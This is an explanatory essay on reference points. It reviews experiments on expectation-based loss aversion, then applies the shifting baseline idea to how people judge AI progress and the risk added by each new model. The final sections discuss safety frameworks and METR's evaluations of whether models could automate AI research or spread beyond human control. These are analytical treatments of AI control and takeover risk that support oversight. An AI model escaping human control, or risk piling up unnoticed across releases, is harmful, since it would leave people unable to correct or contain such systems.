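Kőszegi and Rabin's example of the missing $100 assumes that five minutes is too short for a reference point to adjust, yet participants in these experiments often have only about five minutes between learning the odds and choosing. Heffetz suggested that a new expectation becomes a reference point only once it has sunk in, and that a participant can fully understand a probability before that happens. Ericson and Fuster explained the odds aloud and with graphics, while Heffetz and List used only written instructions.

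To test this idea, Heffetz repeated the exchange experiment in Jerusalem with a water bottle and a chocolate bar. Participants learned that a die roll would decide whether their choice counted, with a chance of either one in six or five in six. Some then rolled a die 18 times, coloured a square blue for each four and red for any other number, and described their own chances in words. Others did the same exercise with odd and even numbers, which had nothing to do with their chances. The first experiment had 269 participants, and a second, which used only the exercise with fours, had 211.

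The table shows how much more often people chose the bottle when the coin had assigned it to them than when it had assigned them the chocolate. For the earlier experiments by Heffetz and List, it gives the same comparison for a mug and a pen.

| | Swap likely | Swap unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant exercise, first experiment | −6 points | 20 points |
| Relevant exercise, second experiment | 9 points | 20 points |
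| Irrelevant exercise | 22 points | 0 points |
| No exercise, Heffetz and List's second experiment | 31 points | 11 points |
| No exercise, Heffetz and List's third experiment | 16 points | 8 points |

After the relevant exercise, people were more attached to the assigned object when they had expected to keep it, whereas in the other groups they were less attached. Across all 822 participants, the difference between the two patterns had a p-value of 0.02, which Heffetz calls suggestive. Better understanding of the odds does not explain the difference, since more than 90% of participants had already answered the questions about them correctly at the first attempt.

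The result also does not match the theory exactly. With η = 1 and λ = 3, the preferred personal equilibrium implies the same choices whether the chance of a swap is one in six or five in six. Explaining the change that Heffetz found would require different parameter values or a less strict version of the equilibrium.

The same idea failed in the effort design. Heffetz gave 127 people at Cornell the task with payments of $0 and $14, and set the overall chance of $14 at either 1 in 12 or 5 in 12. People with the higher chance earned $0.56 less on average after the relevant dice exercise, and $0.84 more after the irrelevant one. He then gave another 120 people a computer demonstration that matched the task more closely, in which they flipped a coin and rolled a die to see what they would have received for different amounts of work. In this group, those with the higher chance earned $1.22 more.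 Chance could easily explain all three differences.

Heffetz speculates that people arrive at a laboratory with expectations about money and effort but none about an unexpected water bottle, so a short exercise may be enough to set a reference point for the bottle but not for money or effort. This could be right, but he had no theory of how expectations sink in and designed the exercises largely by intuition. Unless researchers can independently measure whether an expectation has sunk in, they could explain any failed test by saying that it had not.

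### Gain-seekers

Another explanation for the mixed results is that not everyone is loss-averse. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, point out that earlier tests assumed everyone was. They cite a review by Jonathan Chapman and colleagues, which found that an average of 22% of participants in laboratory studies were gain-seeking, as were up to 59% of people in the general population. If gain-seeking people react to expectations in the opposite way to loss-averse people, the average effect in an experiment could be close to zero even if expectations affect everyone.

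Their effort experiment shows why loss-averse and gain-seeking people should react in opposite ways. Participants transcribed lines of blurry Greek text, with a 50% chance of being paid 20 cents a line. Otherwise they received a fixed payment of $20 or $0. In the high condition, they had a 45% chance overall of receiving the fixed $20 and a 5% chance of receiving $0. The low condition reversed these odds. Each extra line brings a person's piece-rate earnings closer to $20 and further from $0. A loss-averse person dislikes gaps between possible outcomes, so they should work harder when $20 is the more likely alternative. For a gain-seeking person, the possible pleasure of ending up on the better side of a gap outweighs the possible disappointment. They should work harder when $0 is more likely, because extra work widens the gap between their earnings and $0.

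With η = 1, the value of an extra line is 10 × [1 + (p − q)(λ − 1)] cents, where p is the chance of $20 and q is the chance of $0:

| | Low condition | High condition |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse, λ = 2 | 6 cents | 14 cents |
| Gain-seeking, λ = 0.5 | 12 cents | 8 cents |

Campos-Mercade and colleagues began by measuring each person's λ. They asked 500 students in San Diego how many lines they would transcribe at 30 different rates of pay, some fixed and some uncertain. A loss-averse person does less work for an even chance of 10 or 30 cents per line than for a certain 20 cents, and a gain-seeking person does more. Of the 453 students with usable answers, 29% appeared gain-seeking. But for half of the students, the estimate was too imprecise to tell whether their λ was above or below 1, and only 11% were gain-seeking by a statistically significant margin.

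On average, the students chose to do about 26% more work in the high condition. The increase was larger for people with a higher λ, as the theory predicts, although the correlation was only 0.18. But gain-seeking students also did slightly more work in the high condition, when the theory predicts they would do less. Loss-averse students reacted less strongly than their λ implied. Errors in measuring λ would weaken the relationship in this way, but they do not easily explain why gain-seekers worked more on average.

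The second experiment used the exchange design with 1,024 people in Bonn. To estimate λ, Campos-Mercade and colleagues gave each person an object and asked how much they liked and wanted it compared with another. They classed 24% as gain-seeking. Each person then received an object from a different pair and decided whether to swap it. In one condition the choice was final. In the other, people who chose to keep their object still had a 50% chance of having it swapped, so keeping was a gamble, while agreeing to swap guaranteed the other object.

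A loss-averse person should dislike this gamble and become more willing to swap. In the version of the model where the choice resets the reference point, someone with λ = 2 should try to keep the object only if it is worth at least three times as much as the alternative. Someone with λ = 0.5 should try to keep it even if it is worth only 60% as much.

The average effect was zero, with about 38% of people choosing to swap in either condition, but the effect varied clearly with λ. According to the fitted relationship, the risk of a forced swap made someone with λ = 0.5 about 23 percentage points less likely to choose to swap, and someone with λ = 2 about 10 points more likely. A person's taste for particular objects cannot explain this difference, because Campos-Mercade and colleagues measured λ with one pair of objects and tested its effect with another.

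However, the effect changed sign at a λ of about 1.5, whereas the model predicts that it changes sign at 1. The median estimate of λ was 1.34, so the fitted effect was negative for more than half of the participants, including many classed as loss-averse. Campos-Mercade and colleagues accept that other influences, such as the status quo or limited attention, may also have affected people's choices.

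Differences in loss aversion therefore explain some of the earlier failures, but they make results harder to predict. In San Diego, Campos-Mercade and colleagues also estimated λ from choices between lotteries. These estimates had a correlation of only 0.09 with those based on work and did not predict how people reacted to the high condition. Researchers may have to measure loss aversion separately for each kind of decision.

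It may be possible to test for a reference point without measuring λ. *Using Equivalent Offsets to Test Reference Dependence* (2025), a registered plan for three experiments led by a researcher at the National University of Singapore, relies on the fact that raising an outcome and its reference point by the same amount leaves the gain or loss unchanged. Behaviour should therefore stay the same for both loss-averse and gain-seeking people. No results seem to have appeared by December 2026.

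### Which reference points do people use?

People may also differ in which reference point they use. In *Searching for the Reference Point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) asked 139 students and employees at a university in Moldova to make 70 choices between pairs of gambles. One in three participants played out a choice for real, with mean winnings of more than half the average weekly salary. The researchers estimated which of six rules for setting the reference point best explained each person's choices.

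One of the rules sets the reference point at the best outcome a person can guarantee. Suppose the choice is between an even chance of 100 or nothing and a gamble that pays 75 with 25% probability and 25 otherwise. The first could pay nothing, but the second always pays at least 25, so the reference point is 25. Under a more optimistic rule, it is the smaller of the two gambles' highest prizes, which is 75 rather than 100.

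| Reference point | Estimated share of people |
|---|---|
| Status quo | 30% |
| Best guaranteed outcome | 30% |
| All possible outcomes of the gamble, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's model | 20% |
| Smaller of the two highest prizes | 10% |
| Average outcome of the gamble | 6% |
| Most likely outcome | 1% |

The 20% share for Kőszegi and Rabin's rule depends on assuming that people may treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are, which the original model does not assume. When Baillon and colleagues removed this assumption from the rules based on expectations, the share fell to 10%. They also used the version of the model meant for decisions made long before their outcomes, although their participants chose quickly. They could not test the version in which the reference point is the option a person had planned to choose. The low share is therefore evidence against one form of the theory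 more than against expectations as reference points in general.

Baillon and colleagues note that the results of Abeler and colleagues can also be explained by a rule that sets the reference point at the best guaranteed outcome. A student with a fixed payment of €7 who earns at least €7 is certain to receive that much, so €7 is the reference point under this rule as well. The rule does not explain the effort experiment in San Diego. Participants could end up with $0 in both conditions, so their best guaranteed payment and their status quo were the same in both. They still chose to do about 26% more work when $20 was the more likely alternative.

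## Shifting baselines in judgments of AI progress and risk, 1995–2026

A reference point can drift a long way over a working life without anyone noticing. In a short 1995 essay, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later changes from there. Stocks are smaller by the time the next generation starts work, and that lower level becomes the new normal. If stocks fall by 30% over each of four successive careers, every generation sees a loss of 30%, but the total loss is 76%.

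Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome. He thought it led scientists to underestimate the losses from overfishing and to set recovery targets too low. As a remedy, he recommended taking old anecdotes seriously. One was about a colleague's grandfather, who was annoyed in the 1920s by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. Pauly offered an argument and some examples, but no measurements.

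### Getting used to a change, forgetting it, or changing the test

Suppose a fish stock has fallen from 100,000 tonnes to 40,000 and then recovers to 45,000. A biologist who remembers the 100,000 may be pleased because she has got used to 40,000. This is reference dependence as prospect theory describes it, because her reference point has moved but she still knows what happened. A younger colleague may be just as pleased because he thinks 40,000 is the natural level. He is missing a fact, and an old logbook could change his mind. The agency they work for might also lower its definition of a healthy stock from 80,000 tonnes to 40,000. The stock would then count as healthy, even if everyone there remembered the decline and regretted it.

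Pauly was mainly concerned with the missing fact. "Moving the goalposts" usually means changing the definition. All three cases could produce the same cheerful press release, so a researcher can tell them apart only by asking people what they remember, how they feel and what standard they apply.

### How quickly strange weather becomes normal

Frances Moore and colleagues measured a shifting baseline for weather in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies* (2019). They analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States between 2014 and 2016 to see how often people in each county mentioned the weather each week. Unusual temperatures led to more posts about the weather, but the effect faded where the same time of year had been similarly unusual in recent years. They estimated that people mainly compare the weather with that of two to eight years earlier.

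A baseline that follows so closely hides most of a steady trend. A place that warms by 0.03°C a year will be 1.5°C warmer after 50 years, but it will only ever seem 0.15°C warmer than normal if "normal" means the temperature five years earlier.

Moore and colleagues also used software to score the mood of the posts. Repeated extremes drew fewer comments about the weather but lowered people's mood as much as before. If people's reference point had moved, some of the displeasure should have faded too. People seem to have stopped finding the weather remarkable without getting used to its effects. The posts do not show whether they had forgotten what earlier years were like or had just lost interest in the subject.

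The way a record shows change also affects how people judge it. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Grace Liu and colleagues (2025) showed some people a graph of gradually rising temperatures and others a record, with an equivalent trend, of whether a lake had frozen each winter. In experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change about 0.4 standard deviations higher, a small to medium effect. Follow-up experiments suggested that people saw a sudden shift in the yes-or-no data, which Liu and colleagues call an illusion. Yes-or-no data may therefore help people notice a gradual change, but also make it look more abrupt than it was.

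### One record of AI progress, several baselines

AI changes within months, so people's idea of what is normal for it might drift even faster than their idea of what is normal for fish or weather. This is an inference from the research on those two subjects. The comparisons below show how much a judgment of AI depends on the baseline, but they do not show that anyone's baseline moved without their noticing. To test that, researchers could ask the same people every few months what AI could do a year earlier and what it would have to do now to surprise them.

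People might also miss the change without any shift in their baseline, because they never see the improvements. Piper (2025), in *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting*, argued that progress had become less visible to casual observers because AI had outgrown the familiar tests and was improving in more specialised areas.

Measured progress on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many academic fields, can depend heavily on the starting date. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, which is a gain of 66 points and about nine times the earlier score. But an OpenAI system had already reached 26% by mid-February 2025, according to *OpenAI's deep research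 can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam* (McKenna, 2025). Measured from that score, the gain is 48 points and the score has not quite tripled. Some of the early jump probably came from the OpenAI system's ability to search the web.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by their time horizon, which has no maximum score. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes. METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models can finish tasks that take a person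 about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A 40-hour week is 48 times as long as 50 minutes. That is between five and six doublings in 20 months, which agrees with the rate Faisal gives. However, someone who compared each new model only with the best one from six months earlier would see a roughly threefold improvement every time. Progress would look steady, and no single comparison would show the total improvement.

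In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler found that plausible errors in the human times could make a horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, although the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

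### Forecasts as a baseline

A published forecast makes a better baseline than memory because it has a date and its author cannot quietly revise it. Like par in golf, it is known before the outcome. Progress can fall short of a forecast while beating another baseline, as it did in August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that METR's horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, faster than the historical rate of about 210 days. Yet he had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon might already be eight hours by then, and it was well short of that.

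Many recent arguments use *AI 2027* as the baseline. In this scenario, published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, AI increasingly takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies and concluded that real-world AI was far behind the scenario. According to Faisal's summary of the figures, AI had an 80% success rate on tasks that took a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 minutes at Google. The scenario implied that AI could complete tasks more than 100 times as long at the same success rate.

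Others used the same scenario and reached very different conclusions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cited an estimate by the AI Futures Project that events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. In November, the scenario's creators calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had placed five months later (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

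| Comparison with *AI 2027* | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | Length of real tasks that AI completes with 80% success | Scenario over 100 times too high |
| Todd | Overall pace of events | 70–90% of the predicted pace |
| Lifland and colleagues | How much AI speeds up AI research | Five months ahead |

The scenario's date is fixed, so a moving baseline cannot explain the disagreement. The comparisons use different measures of progress, each with its own weaknesses. Lifland and colleagues relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

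Naam's comparison depends heavily on the success rate required. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. At a success rate near 50%, then, the horizon is hours rather than minutes. Requiring 80% makes sense for someone who wants to leave an agent unattended, but that threshold is sensitive to failures unrelated to a task's length. If more than one in five of the tasks that employees delegated were impossible, even a perfect agent could not reach 80%. Critics have raised this problem with Naam.

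Naam also compared the company data with extrapolations from METR's chart. For the models that the companies were using, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. When he used an estimate for the best model available on 1 September, the ratios rose to 133 and 177. METR had not measured these horizons directly. Naam inferred them from an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that this index followed METR's measure closely until METR's measure reached its limit. The index may not be as reliable a guide beyond that point.

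Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss, because an error of the size that ErnestScribbler considered would still leave the extrapolations more than ten times too high. OpenAI's own accounts also support the general point. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

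METR's November results help reconcile the two views, because the new tests included work that a computer cannot easily mark. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America. This is a clear improvement on last year's models, but still not good enough for someone at METR who needs a new evaluation. METR included only a few such tasks, so it is hard to say how quickly models are improving at them.

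Most of the measured acceleration has come from programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that these fields are well suited to training by trial and error because answers are easy to check automatically, and that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Todd's review of past forecasts also shows strong progress in both fields. In 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He also reports that most members of a forecasting panel expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Naam's figures of 9 and 16 minutes also use an 80% success rate, but for tasks that employees needed done.

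Forecasters who write down their expectations can catch their own mistakes quickly. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, compared with about five for the best model in January. The new estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra already considered the January forecast much too cautious. Without a written number, Cotra could easily have misremembered expecting something like this all along.

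### Moving the goalposts

People who think AI is advancing quickly often complain that critics name a feat that would impress them, then name a harder one as soon as a machine achieves it. Mathematics shows how far expectations had to move. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Critics who now say such problems were never a good test of intelligence should explain why so few people said so in 2024.

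Critics can reply that a system may pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Epoch AI describes "benchmaxxing", in which developers pursue high benchmark scores while their models lag in the underlying skills. A milestone can also matter less than people expected. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recalls that a year earlier, many people hoped or feared that software output would explode and engineers would become obsolete once AI could write nearly all code. Many companies have since reached that point, but according to Narayanan, they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off.

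This reply is strongest when the critic accepts that AI passed the original test. Narayanan accepts this but argues that people drew the wrong conclusion from it. Optimists had tied the milestone to a prediction about jobs and output, so checking that prediction is also fair. But the complaint is justified if a critic decides what the test should have been only after seeing the result. This is the free-parameter problem again, because someone who can choose the standard afterwards can call almost any result a failure.

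New tests are sometimes necessary even when nobody is trying to avoid an unwelcome result. AI benchmarks "get created and solved with clockwork regularity", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), and once every good model gets nearly everything right, a test can no longer rank them. People may then compare models only on the latest test, where scores are low again, and lose sight of earlier gains. To address this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses statistics to join many benchmarks into a single scale. The scale lets researchers compare old and new models, and so serves much the same purpose as Pauly's old fishing records.

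### How much danger is added danger?

Companies that build advanced AI publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. To decide whether a model adds danger, they have to choose what to compare it with.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 mostly used fixed dates as baselines. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI asked whether a model gave novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline was 2024, and the most serious threshold was a generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time it took that year. Because these baselines are fixed, a model cannot count as safe merely because last year's model was nearly as dangerous. OpenAI took extra precautions with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent after it could not rule out that they would help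 people make biological weapons, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

The same framework also let OpenAI move the baseline in one situation. It could adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

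A company can sensibly take existing models into account when it judges the risk of a new one. If criminals can already get the same help from a model that anyone can download, withholding a second model prevents very little. But a company that only ever makes this comparison can approve a large increase in danger one small step at a time. Suppose it releases a new model whenever that model makes a certain kind of attack at most 10% more likely than the previous model did. If every model adds the full 10%, the attack is 61% more likely after five releases and about 2.6 times as likely after ten. If the company had set a limit of 50% above the original level, it would have had to stop before the fifth release.

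Competition can have the same effect. If two companies take turns releasing models and each measures added risk against the other's latest model, both can truthfully say that their own releases added little. Unlike Pauly's scientists, everyone involved may remember the original level of risk, but it drops out of the discussion because they compare each model only with the last one.

Evaluators outside the companies also use recent models as a baseline. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR asked whether the model was a "low-risk incremental improvement" on GPT-5. Asking only this would let risk build up over a series of small improvements. But METR also asked whether further development over the next six months could lead to AI that automates AI research or spreads beyond human control. A model could fail that test even if it were only a small improvement on GPT-5.

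Assessments of single models can also miss risks that build up across companies. METR (2025) planned to assess each developer rather than each model, then combine the results to judge whether the industry posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of AI.
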